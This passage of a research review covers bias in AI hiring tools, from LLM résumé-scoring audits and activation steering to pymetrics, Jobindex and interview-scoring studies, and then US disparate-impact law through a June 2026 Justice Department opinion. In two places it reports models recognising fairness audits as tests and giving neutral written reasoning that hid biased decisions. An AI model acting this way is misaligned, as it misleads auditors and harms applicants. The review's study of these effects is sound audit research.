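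All 18 models gave degree holders higher average ratings, much as some hiring managers keep using degrees as a criterion after their employer drops the requirement. This preference is hard to justify here, because a degree should add little information about a candidate who already has three years of strong performance ratings in the same kind of work.

The name of the college matters less consistently. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) took 400 pairs of real résumés and job advertisements from 40 occupations and replaced the applicants' names and colleges. The new colleges were Ivy League, historically black, women's or little known. Twelve models, the newest being GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, scored each match from 1 to 10. College names influenced the scores in more occupations than race or sex did. For Llama 3.1, they influenced scores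 in 40% of occupations, up from 20% for the previous version.

Those percentages measure how often a college had any influence, however slight. For Llama 3.1, replacing an Ivy League college with a historically black or women's college changed the average score by less than 0.04 points in every type of occupation. For GPT-4o, the change was almost always zero. Iso and colleagues are right that audits should include colleges, but their results for later models give little evidence of a large effect.

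Smaller details can also work as proxies. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared anonymised résumés that were identical except for one line listing a language. None of the 98 jobs asked for a particular language, yet in all four models the résumé with a Chinese-associated language beat the version without the line more often than résumés with other languages did. An extra language can be useful even when an advertisement doesn't mention it, so the preference may partly be credit for a skill, but that would not explain why some languages helped more than others.

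The evidence on career gaps is less direct. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether candidates with employment gaps perform as well as those without, and all ten leaned towards yes. A stated opinion is weak evidence of how a model would score a résumé with a two-year gap. The models' answers also can't be checked for accuracy, because the researchers knew of no published study that had settled the question. The evidence on graduation years is also indirect. Chupilkin found a small penalty for "old" applicants, which suggests that a date revealing someone's age could lower their score, but his experiment stated age openly and included no dates.

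### Instructions to ignore race and sex

An employer might try to prevent bias by telling the model to judge on merit alone. Earlier researchers found that such instructions worked well in simple tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether they still work in conditions closer to real hiring.

Researchers gave language models real résumés from the information technology sector, with names signalling race and sex. They tried four instructions, from a brief reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models showed little bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, despite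 the instructions. The gaps always favoured black over white applicants and women over men.

A college affiliation could have a similar effect without a name. Karvonen and Marks added a line to résumés about membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. This led some models to make biased decisions. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications and did not reveal the bias.

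Changing the model's internal calculations worked better than giving it instructions. As a model reads, it turns text into lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction associated with race. While the model read a new résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two averages along that direction. They did the same for sex. These changes usually reduced the gaps to below 1% and always to below 2.5%. The method resembles the correction described earlier, in which a tool gives every applicant the same value for group membership.

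The researchers had derived the adjustment for race from separate texts, yet it also reduced the gap between colleges. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college. The adjustment lowered general ability by under 0.5% in two of the open models and by 1% to 3.7% in the Gemma 3 models. An employer can use the method only if it has access to the model's internal workings, which suppliers of closed models do not normally give.

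### Why experiments disagree about who benefits

In the best-known early result, according to Webster, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that models favoured résumés with white names over those with black names in 85% of tests, with the strongest bias against black men. They studied retrieval, in which software ranks résumés by how closely their text matches a job description, so the models did not explicitly assess each applicant.

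Later models often favour black or female candidates instead. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of 14 models that favoured white names. The other 13, all from 2024 or later, either showed no clear gap or favoured black names, by up to 3 percentage points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train models against bias first overcorrected and then improved. That is plausible, but their evidence for the earlier bias comes from a single model.

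The way bias is measured can affect how biased a model appears. Iso and colleagues found no clear sign of racial bias in GPT-3.5-turbo, but their regression sets very small effects to zero. A difference that changes two in every hundred yes-or-no answers may also barely move a score on a 1-to-10 scale.

How explicitly an experiment signals race and sex also affects the results. Chupilkin told the models each applicant's race and sex directly. Castleman and colleagues used both names and more explicit signals, such as an award from a professional association for black or white people. With the explicit signals, models wrongly chose a white man over an equally qualified rival in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. But GPT-5 showed negligible differences when it had to choose, and the usual advantage for black and female candidates shrank or reversed for a sales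 job that required German.

Explicit labels can also put women and minorities at a disadvantage, depending on how the job advertisement is worded. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models with differently worded advertisements. Assertive, stereotypically masculine wording lowered women's scores, and coded exclusionary language lowered non-white candidates' scores by much more. The labels again had the largest influence on scores. An audit that uses only neutral advertisements would miss this disadvantage.

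Models may also detect that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications that differed only in the name. When four copies of the same résumé appeared side by side under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties may have occurred simply because the résumés were otherwise identical.

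The researchers then disguised the test by mixing candidates of different quality while keeping the applications equally strong overall for each race. In this version, the models' output identified it as a fairness test without prompting only 2% of the time. The hiring decisions still did not clearly differ by race. Candidates with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race or sex that the experiment detected.

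These results conflict with Gao and colleagues' less than they seem to. Both teams tested a version of Qwen3.5, an open Chinese model, and Gao and colleagues found that it favoured black names by about one percentage point. Vohra and Ravikiran pooled five models and used only 12 basic résumés for hiring, so a gap of that size in one model could easily disappear in their average. For recent models, the direct effect of a name is usually small, but it can be larger with an explicit label, a strict quota or a hostile advertisement.

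### The limits of invented résumés

Factorial experiments deliberately remove the correlations that cause much of the adverse impact in real hiring. Hoffmann and colleagues gave men and women the same experience on average, so their near-zero effect for female names says nothing about a pool in which women have less. Suppose that 40% of the women and 30% of the men who apply have too little experience. With a penalty of 2.25 points, women's average score would be lower by

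0.10 × 2.25 = 0.225 points

This is about a hundred times the average effect of a female name in the study, and a name-swap test would not detect it. Yu and colleagues' population-based résumés are better for measuring such gaps.

Like audits of human employers, these experiments did not measure job performance, so they cannot show whether the applicants a model scores higher would do the job better. They also do not show who would be hired, since a recruiter may overrule the score. However, human reviewers may not correct a model's bias. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people who reviewed them.

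The results also become outdated quickly. Hoffmann and colleagues tested a single model, and Webster tested free chatbots from mid-2025 that have since had several successors. Suppliers can change a model without changing the product built on it, so an employer would have to repeat the tests after each update, using its own instructions and job advertisements. Castleman and colleagues designed their method for this purpose, and it can generate new pairs of résumés from any current vacancy.

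## Records from hiring tools in use

Records of real recruitment cover people who wanted the job and whose schooling and experience differ in ways that invented résumés leave out. However, the records are incomplete, because employers and suppliers keep them for their own purposes and seldom let researchers see them.

### A computerised test at a retail chain

One of the best older records comes from the retail chain mentioned earlier, where a computerised personality test left the minority share of new hires about the same even though minority applicants scored lower on it. Autor and Scarborough studied 1,363 stores that adopted the test within about a year. In an early draft, *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2004), they date the adoption to 1999 and 2000 and note that both the old and new hiring systems included face-to-face interviews.

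A low impact ratio shows how a test compares with choosing applicants at random, which the chain had never done. If its managers already passed minority applicants at 75% of the rate for others, a test with the same ratio would not have changed the make-up of the workforce. To predict how a tool will change its workforce, an employer needs to know the impact ratio of the method it replaces.

The increase in new employees' length of stay was about the same for minority workers and others. Most later studies have no comparable results because they do not follow people into the job. However, staying longer does not necessarily mean working well, and Scarborough worked for Unicru, a supplier of computerised hiring tests.

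### Online games and pooled impact ratios

The largest record of a hiring tool in use comes from pymetrics, a supplier that screens applicants with online games. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained data on 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants assessed by pymetrics play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning. For each job, pymetrics collects game results from at least 50 people who already do that job for the employer. It then trains a model to distinguish their results from those of random people in its own database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. The employer chooses the staff and could pick its best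 performers, but the model learns only to recognise people who play the games as those staff do.

On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues did not see what employers did with these applications, but treat them as rejected because a typical position drew 2,404 applications and few employers could read them all.

The games don't include an applicant's race, sex, name, college or career gaps. Pymetrics also tried to remove group differences from each model before using it. Its own researchers had published selection rates for all applications together, and no group's rate fell below the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

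The result changed when they tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
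|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) would count as having adverse impact against black applicants. If the models had recommended black applicants for the 82 positions as often as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications (about 29%) would have passed. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

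A small example shows how pooling can hide a gap. Suppose a supplier screens applicants for two jobs:

| Job | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 200 of 500 (40%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse worker | 350 of 500 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 266 of 500 (53.2%) | 0.97 |

Pooling the two jobs makes the gap look smaller than it is for the analyst job, because pass rates for the warehouse job are equal across groups. Black applicants in the example also apply more often for the job with the higher pass rate, which raises their overall rate. Pooling can also make gaps in opposite directions cancel out. At Berkeley, pooling had the opposite effect and produced a gap in admissions that disappeared when each department was looked at separately.

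Bommasani and colleagues argue that the four-fifths rule should apply to each position, because its purpose is to show whether a particular employer discriminates. This seems right, since equal treatment of warehouse applicants does not help a black applicant for an analyst job. Even grouping similar jobs can hide adverse impact. Across 115 business and finance positions, the ratio for black applicants was 0.83, above the rule's threshold of 0.8, but 16 of those positions showed adverse impact after the correction. They note that New York City's official example of a bias audit appears to merge data from several employers.

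The count of 82 could be too high or too low. The method compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and the best result may partly reflect luck, which could exaggerate some gaps. But the researchers analyzed a position only if at least 30 applicants had stated their race, so they could not test most of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against black applicants.

The study did not test validity, because the records include no measure of anyone's work. An employer might be able to justify a low ratio if planning ability matters in the job and the games measure it well. Bommasani and colleagues also could not tell whether a different model would have worked as well for the employers with smaller gaps. Their results show that an employer can discard the whole résumé, including any possible proxies, and still select racial groups at very different rates.

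### Applicants whom every model rejected

Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for any other application in that time, so one bad session can count against someone for most of a year. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models used for positions at more than one company.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation at all, and among those who applied to ten, 4% received none. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the expected shares would have been much lower:

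- Four positions: 0.418⁴ = 3%
- Ten positions: 0.418¹⁰ = 0.02%

The researchers used a more careful baseline, calculated from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed share exceeded it for every number of applications. But the 4% figure represents only about 20 people, because only 522 applied to exactly ten positions.

The researchers also ran the game results of 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to models that had screened people with similar job searches. Under this limit, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

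This is some evidence that a shared supplier can create a bottleneck. It is weaker evidence that the models were wrong, because separate employers would often reject a weak applicant too. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, where rejections were close to what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be about equally attractive, which gave employers little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ more, so some of the agreement between pymetrics models may reflect real differences in suitability.

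### Recruiters and an algorithm at Jobindex

An algorithm's recommendations may matter less when people choose from them. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* compares recruiters with an algorithm at Jobindex, a Danish job portal. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen the algorithm's list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. The algorithm compares the text of the advertisement with the text of each CV. Jobindex trained it on candidates' replies to recruiters about earlier jobs.

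The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters looked at the algorithm's list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for 21,695. The main measure is the share of women in the database who were selected for a vacancy, divided by the share of men. To calculate this for the algorithm alone, the researchers took as many names from the top of each list as the recruiter had contacted for that vacancy.

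| Method of selection | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates taken from the list | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Only the algorithm's selection and the candidates recruiters took from its list fall below 0.8. The paper suggests that the algorithm learned from a time when recruiters could still see names and photographs, though the study did not test this. Recruiters working without the list began with equally unbalanced search results, but their choices narrowed the gap, raising the ratio from 0.687 among the candidates they saw to 0.813 among those they contacted.

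The paper concludes that recruiters and the algorithm together produce the fairest lists. This is less certain, because recruiters decided when to use the recommendations. The algorithm made a list for every vacancy, which allows a rough check. The ratio for the algorithm's lists was 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters looked at the list and 0.699 overall, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. The skipped vacancies probably suited fewer of the women in the database. The difference of about 0.03 between the two groups of vacancies could explain most of the 0.04 by which the combined method's ratio exceeded that of unaided recruiters.

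These ratios also do not compare equally qualified people, because they include everyone with a CV online. If women's CVs are concentrated in fields with few vacancies, the ratio will be below 1 even if recruiters treat every qualified person alike. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the people contacted with others who had CVs in the same job category. Men still had the advantage in 74 of 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 for childcare, where most CVs were women's, but 1.39 for executives and board members. A category is still much broader than a qualification, since it can include both a trained electrician and someone who wants to become one.

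Jobindex does not know who got the jobs. About 15% of the candidates it contacted replied positively, and recruiters got slightly more positive replies for vacancies where the candidate lists were more gender-balanced. The correlation was only 0.067, but it gives no sign that contacting more women made the lists less relevant. However, a positive reply only shows that a candidate is interested in a job, not whether they can do it.

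### AI and human scores for the same interviews

For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a Monash University working paper, researchers advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to record answers to five interview questions without an interviewer. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters each scored the 1,019 completed interviews from 0 to 5.

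The tool came from an interview platform used by over 60% of the 100 largest American companies. Its only input was a transcript of the answers, and its developers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews scored by experts. The four recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, so they had information about sex and race that the tool did not get directly.

The table gives average scores in standard deviations from the overall average, then the make-up of the highest-scoring groups. "Minority" here mainly means black and Hispanic applicants, because Asian workers are well represented in technology.

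| | AI | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, women | +0.14 | −0.05 |
| Average score, men | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Average score, minority applicants | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Average score, white and Asian applicants | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| Men in the top 25% | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| Men in the top 10% | 42.2% | 62.9% |
| Minority applicants in the top 10% | 42.0% | 30.0% |

Men made up 58.8% of the people scored, so these shares can be converted into impact ratios:

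- Men in the AI's top 10%: (42.2 ÷ 58.8) ÷ (57.8 ÷ 41.2) = 0.51
- Women in the recruiters' top 10%: (37.1 ÷ 41.2) ÷ (62.9 ÷ 58.8) = 0.84

Avery and colleagues correctly present the AI's shortlist as the more diverse one. But men pass at about half the rate of women, so it is also the shortlist that would invite scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Whether this disparity is a fault depends on how well the scores identify good candidates.

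The researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later and found about 80% of them. Around 44% had a new job or role. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 3.9 points for a recruiter's score. With both scores in one model, the AI score's effect was 6.8 points and the recruiter score's fell to 0.9. Among people who had been unemployed, the separate effects on finding work were 7.9 points for the AI score and 1.2 for the recruiter score.

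The AI's score probably predicted better than the recruiters' score, but both were weak predictors. The AI's score accounted for 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role (a correlation of 0.14), and the recruiters' score accounted for 0.6% (a correlation of 0.08). The difference was only weakly significant for this outcome. The AI's score predicted about equally well for men and women, and for minority and other applicants, which is some evidence against the idea that it simply overrated women.

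Finding a job is also different from doing it well. Other employers decided who got these jobs, and some may have used the same popular platform. If so, the AI's score would partly predict the AI's own later decisions.

Avery and colleagues attribute the recruiters' weaker results partly to habits of judgement. The recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated at over 0.80 with their scores for later answers, compared with roughly 0.5 for the AI, which suggests that they formed an early impression and kept to it. Their scores also drifted during the day. The study included only four recruiters, so it cannot show how common these habits are.

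A second commercial program compared applicants' résumés with the job descriptions. Men made up 55.7% of the top-scoring quarter, close to their share of all applicants. Among people who also completed the interview, those with a résumé score one standard deviation higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to get a new job or role, and this difference remained after the researchers accounted for interview scores. The skills, education and experience listed on résumés therefore added some information beyond the interview scores.

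The recorded interview deterred many applicants. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to confirm their interest, 85% did so, while 68% of those invited to a live video interview took part and 40% of those asked to record their answers completed the task. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording. An employer using this system could therefore lose proportionally more women than men before scoring begins, and an audit of completed interviews would not detect the loss.

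### A model that also tries unfamiliar profiles

A model trained on past interviews has little evidence about the kinds of people recruiters seldom invited. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested whether a model could do better by sometimes choosing unfamiliar applicants to learn about them. They used a company's records to simulate what their two models would have done, but the company did not use either model.

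The records cover 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and the company hired about one in ten of those it interviewed. Black and Hispanic people submitted 13% of the applications but received under 5% of the jobs, so the company probably hired fewer than 30 of them.

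The standard model used the 2,617 interviews from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. Its features included education, work history and referrals, as well as race and sex. The exploring model started from the same prediction and added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus

The bonus is larger when an applicant's features are unusual among past interviewees. In the simplest case, with one rare yes-or-no feature, it is about 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of past interviewees who had the feature. An applicant with a theatre degree would get a bonus of 0.45 if 5 past interviewees had one, and 0.14 if 50 did. The bonus shrinks as more theatre graduates are interviewed, so the model will stop choosing them if they do badly.

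Both models then selected applicants from 2018 and early 2019, choosing as many as the recruiters had interviewed. Li and colleagues updated the models after every 100 applicants.

| | Black and Hispanic | White | Asian | Women | Hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13.3% | 28.5% | 58.2% | 34% | unknown |
| Recruiters' choices | 9.4% | 33.8% | 56.8% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 40.2% | 55.5% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
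| Exploring model | 24.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The standard model chose more women than the recruiters did but cut the share of black and Hispanic people by more than half. The impact ratio for black and Hispanic applicants compared with white applicants was 0.60 under the recruiters and 0.22 under this model. The exploring model reversed the pattern, and its estimated hiring rate was only slightly lower. However, it selected Asian applicants at 0.40 times the rate of black and Hispanic applicants, so an employer using it would still have to explain adverse impact.

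The estimated hiring rates depend on applicants who were never interviewed, whose outcomes Li and colleagues inferred from interviewees with similar features. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had rejected weak applicants for reasons missing from the data. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and interviewees chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones. This suggests that the recruiters had little useful information that the models lacked.

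Li and colleagues also made a comparison that needs no estimates, and it supports the same conclusion. They ranked everyone the company had interviewed, using each model and a model of the recruiters' preferences, and compared the top halves. The company had hired about 17% of the people who were in the top half only under the standard model, and 7% of those who were there only under the model of recruiters' preferences. The exploring model did about as well as the standard one.

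Being hired is an imperfect measure of a candidate's quality because it depends on the judgement of the company's interviewers, who also graded candidates on cultural fit. The few performance ratings available suggest that selecting candidates with the models did not lower later job performance, but Li and colleagues describe this evidence as noisy.

Using race and sex as inputs would create legal problems for an employer. Li and colleagues report that an exploring model that didn't use them still selected more black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. Unlike the standard model, it gave a chance to people with unusual education or work histories, which could show whether the company's past preferences were right.

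### Missing data and control of access

None of these records would let an employer check everything it needs to know about a tool.

| Study | Information on race and sex | Later outcomes | Source of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and Scarborough | Minority status | Time in the job, for people hired | A researcher worked for a test supplier |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Race for 40% of applicants, sex for 48% | None | Agreement with the supplier |
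| *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* | Sex for about 77% of CVs, no race | Replies from people contacted | A researcher works for the portal |
| Avery and colleagues | Both for nearly everyone interviewed | Careers of about 80% after a year | The researchers' own experiment |
| Li and colleagues | Both | Hiring decisions, for people interviewed | Records from an unnamed company |

Missing demographic data can hide adverse impact altogether. Bommasani and colleagues expect fuller data to reveal more affected positions, which is likely, but people who state their race may differ from those who don't. Guessing missing data can work well for some traits. When the Jobindex researchers could guess a user's sex from a first name, the guess matched what the user had reported about 99% of the time, but their method would not have worked for disability.

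Validity is harder to judge when there are no outcomes for rejected applicants. Avery and colleagues come closest to filling this gap because they followed people with both low and high scores, much as an ideal validation study would. But these people went to different employers, so the researchers could not compare their work. The retail study has better information about what happened on the job, but only for people who passed the screening.

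Researchers also depend on the companies they study. Pymetrics could ask Bommasani and colleagues to remove confidential information, but nothing else, and could not veto their findings. However, their access ended in December 2025 and the agreement required them to delete the data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without the company's permission. Suppliers that expect unfavourable results have little reason to share data. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other suppliers from doing so, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as European law already does for very large online platforms.

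## What courts and regulators accept as job-related

American law on irrelevant qualifications begins with Griggs v. Duke Power, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. At a power station in North Carolina, Duke Power had employed black workers only in the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. In 1955 it began to require a high-school diploma for the other departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men, which gives the diploma rule an impact ratio of about 0.35.

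Employees without diplomas who had joined the better departments before 1955 were still doing the work well and winning promotion, so the diploma was unnecessary. The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that intent did not matter. It rejected both the diploma requirement and the tests because a requirement that shut out black applicants had to be related to job performance, and a test had to measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

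Courts have accepted degree requirements for some jobs. In Spurlock v. United Airlines (1972), a federal appeals court let the airline require a college degree and 500 hours of flying from applicants to be flight officers. United's evidence for the degree requirement was thin, mainly managers' testimony that graduates coped better with pilots' classroom training. The court accepted it, reasoning that an employer has a lighter burden of proof when a job demands great skill and mistakes endanger the public.

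The Supreme Court was stricter with a paper mill in Albemarle Paper v. Moody (1975). The mill had correlated its test scores with supervisors' rankings, but had asked the supervisors only which of two workers was better, so the Court could not tell what criteria they had used. Many models learn from ratings whose criteria are just as unclear.

### The three-step test and a degree filter

In 1989 Wards Cove v. Atonio, a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, made these claims harder to win by leaving workers to prove that a requirement had no business justification. Congress reversed that part of the decision in 1991 and wrote a three-step test into Title VII:

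1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less impact.

Suppose a résumé tool rejects everyone without a degree from the imaginary pool of 200 applicants used earlier. It passes 60 of the 100 people in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.5. A statistician would check whether the gap could be chance by dividing it by its standard error:

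z = (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 4.3

Courts usually look for a value of about 2 or more, so the applicants can show a disparity. They can also identify a specific practice, because the filter is a single rule. This is harder with a model that weighs thousands of terms, but the statute lets a court treat a whole selection process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. That probably covers a language model that turns a résumé into a single rating.

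In Griggs, the Court held Duke Power responsible for a rule that limited access to jobs because of unequal schooling, even though segregated schools had caused the gap. That reasoning would also apply if the employer argued that universities caused the gap here.

At the second step, the employer can use any of the three kinds of evidence that the Uniform Guidelines accept. The first is a correlation with job performance. This would be easy to show in the pool, where 78% of degree holders are skilled compared with 27% of the others, but real employers would find a much weaker link. The second is the content of the job. For requirements about past training and experience, including the amount, the Guidelines call for a resemblance between what people learned or did and what the job involves. A nursing degree resembles the work of a nurse, but requiring claims handlers to have any bachelor's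 degree lacks this link to the job, since a history degree would satisfy it. The third is evidence that the degree measures a trait, such as reasoning ability, but an employer that relies on this may be asked why it didn't test reasoning directly.

The Guidelines do not accept a test's general reputation or its publisher's promotional literature as evidence of validity, so an employer that buys a screening tool needs other evidence.

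Courts have disagreed about how strictly to interpret "business necessity". In Lanning v. SEPTA (1999), the Third Circuit held that the pass mark on a running test for transit police had to reflect the minimum required to do the job successfully. Few general degree requirements would meet that standard, because most employers have someone without a degree who does the job well. Other courts have required only that a selection criterion be clearly related to the work.

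The third step matters most when the feature predicts performance. Suppose a short work test passes 80% of skilled applicants and 20% of unskilled ones, in both groups.

| | People who pass | Skilled people among them | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree filter | 90 | 70 (78%) | 0.5 |
| Work test | 100 | 80 (80%) | 1.0 |

The test finds ten more skilled people and removes the disparity. An employer that knew about the test but kept the filter would have a weak case, unless the test cost too much. The federal government has now taken a side on how much extra cost an employer must accept, among other points.

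### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the EEOC's chair had requested. It keeps the three steps but makes each easier for employers.

- **Cause.** Applicants must prove, from the first pleading onward, that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
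- **Job-relatedness.** Requirements are presumptively job-related. The opinion lists background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores (from the American college entrance exam) and high-school graduation requirements. Only a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness" can lead to liability.
- **Alternatives.** The applicant must prove that another practice would be equally effective and have less impact. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

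Under this reading, the employer can easily defend the degree filter. If the work test costs $10 per applicant, the employer can point out that testing 200 applicants would cost $2,000, while the filter costs nothing. The 25 skilled people in group B who have no degree would then have no claim.

The constitutional argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, or to push private employers into doing so.
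2. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another.
3. If unequal results alone make an employer liable, it will protect itself by watching its racial numbers and adjusting them.
4. Disparate-impact law is therefore constitutional only as a way to "smoke out" practices that are probably intentional discrimination.

The main example for the third premise is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was itself racial discrimination, since the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The fourth premise is based on Louisiana v. Callais, a 2026 decision that narrowed a voting-rights law in a similar way. On this theory, the third step becomes a test for pretext. An employer looks as if it wanted the disparity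 if it turns down an alternative with no drawbacks, but not if the alternative has drawbacks such as higher cost.

Griggs is an awkward precedent for the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, because the Court struck down a high-school diploma requirement in that case. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced the new tests on the day the law took effect. That is a fair account of the company, but the Supreme Court decided the case on the basis that nobody had proved discriminatory intent, and said that good intentions would not make the rule lawful.

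The presumption in favour of employers is also hard to reconcile with the statute. The 1991 Act requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness, and defines that word as meeting the burden of persuasion. Congress chose this language to undo Wards Cove. The Act also requires courts to assess alternatives under the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before Wards Cove, yet the opinion cites Wards Cove for its rule about cost. The rule does date from a 1988 opinion, but only four justices joined that part of it.

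A group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July. The law firm Husch Blackwell summarizes their arguments in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that refers to effects. They object that the opinion relies on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in Ricci and offers no evidence that employers respond to the law by making decisions based on race. They also call disparate-impact law one of the few safeguards that make employers examine automated tools.

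The empirical objection seems to deserve the most attention, because the constitutional argument depends on how employers behave. New Haven is one example of an employer that reacted badly. Employers can also respond lawfully by finding a better test, and the retail chain's personality test shows that this need not reduce the minority share of new hires.

The opinion makes a stronger practical point about the Guidelines themselves, which by its count list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates a test with performance, 19 for one based on job content and 25 for one based on a trait. Even without the paperwork, a small firm can't run the first kind of study, because detecting a true correlation of 0.2 with reasonable confidence takes about 190 employees with both test scores and performance ratings. A large employer or a supplier with hundreds of customers has no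 such excuse. The Guidelines also let smaller firms rely on studies done elsewhere if the jobs are similar.

One part of the opinion widens protection by interpreting disparate-impact law as covering majority groups on the same terms as minorities. Men could therefore challenge degree requirements, which now favour women.

By long custom, federal agencies follow the Office's opinions, but courts do not have to. Husch Blackwell notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or override the Supreme Court, and that applicants can still sue, as can state agencies under their own laws. The opinion states in a footnote that age raises different constitutional questions, which it does not address.

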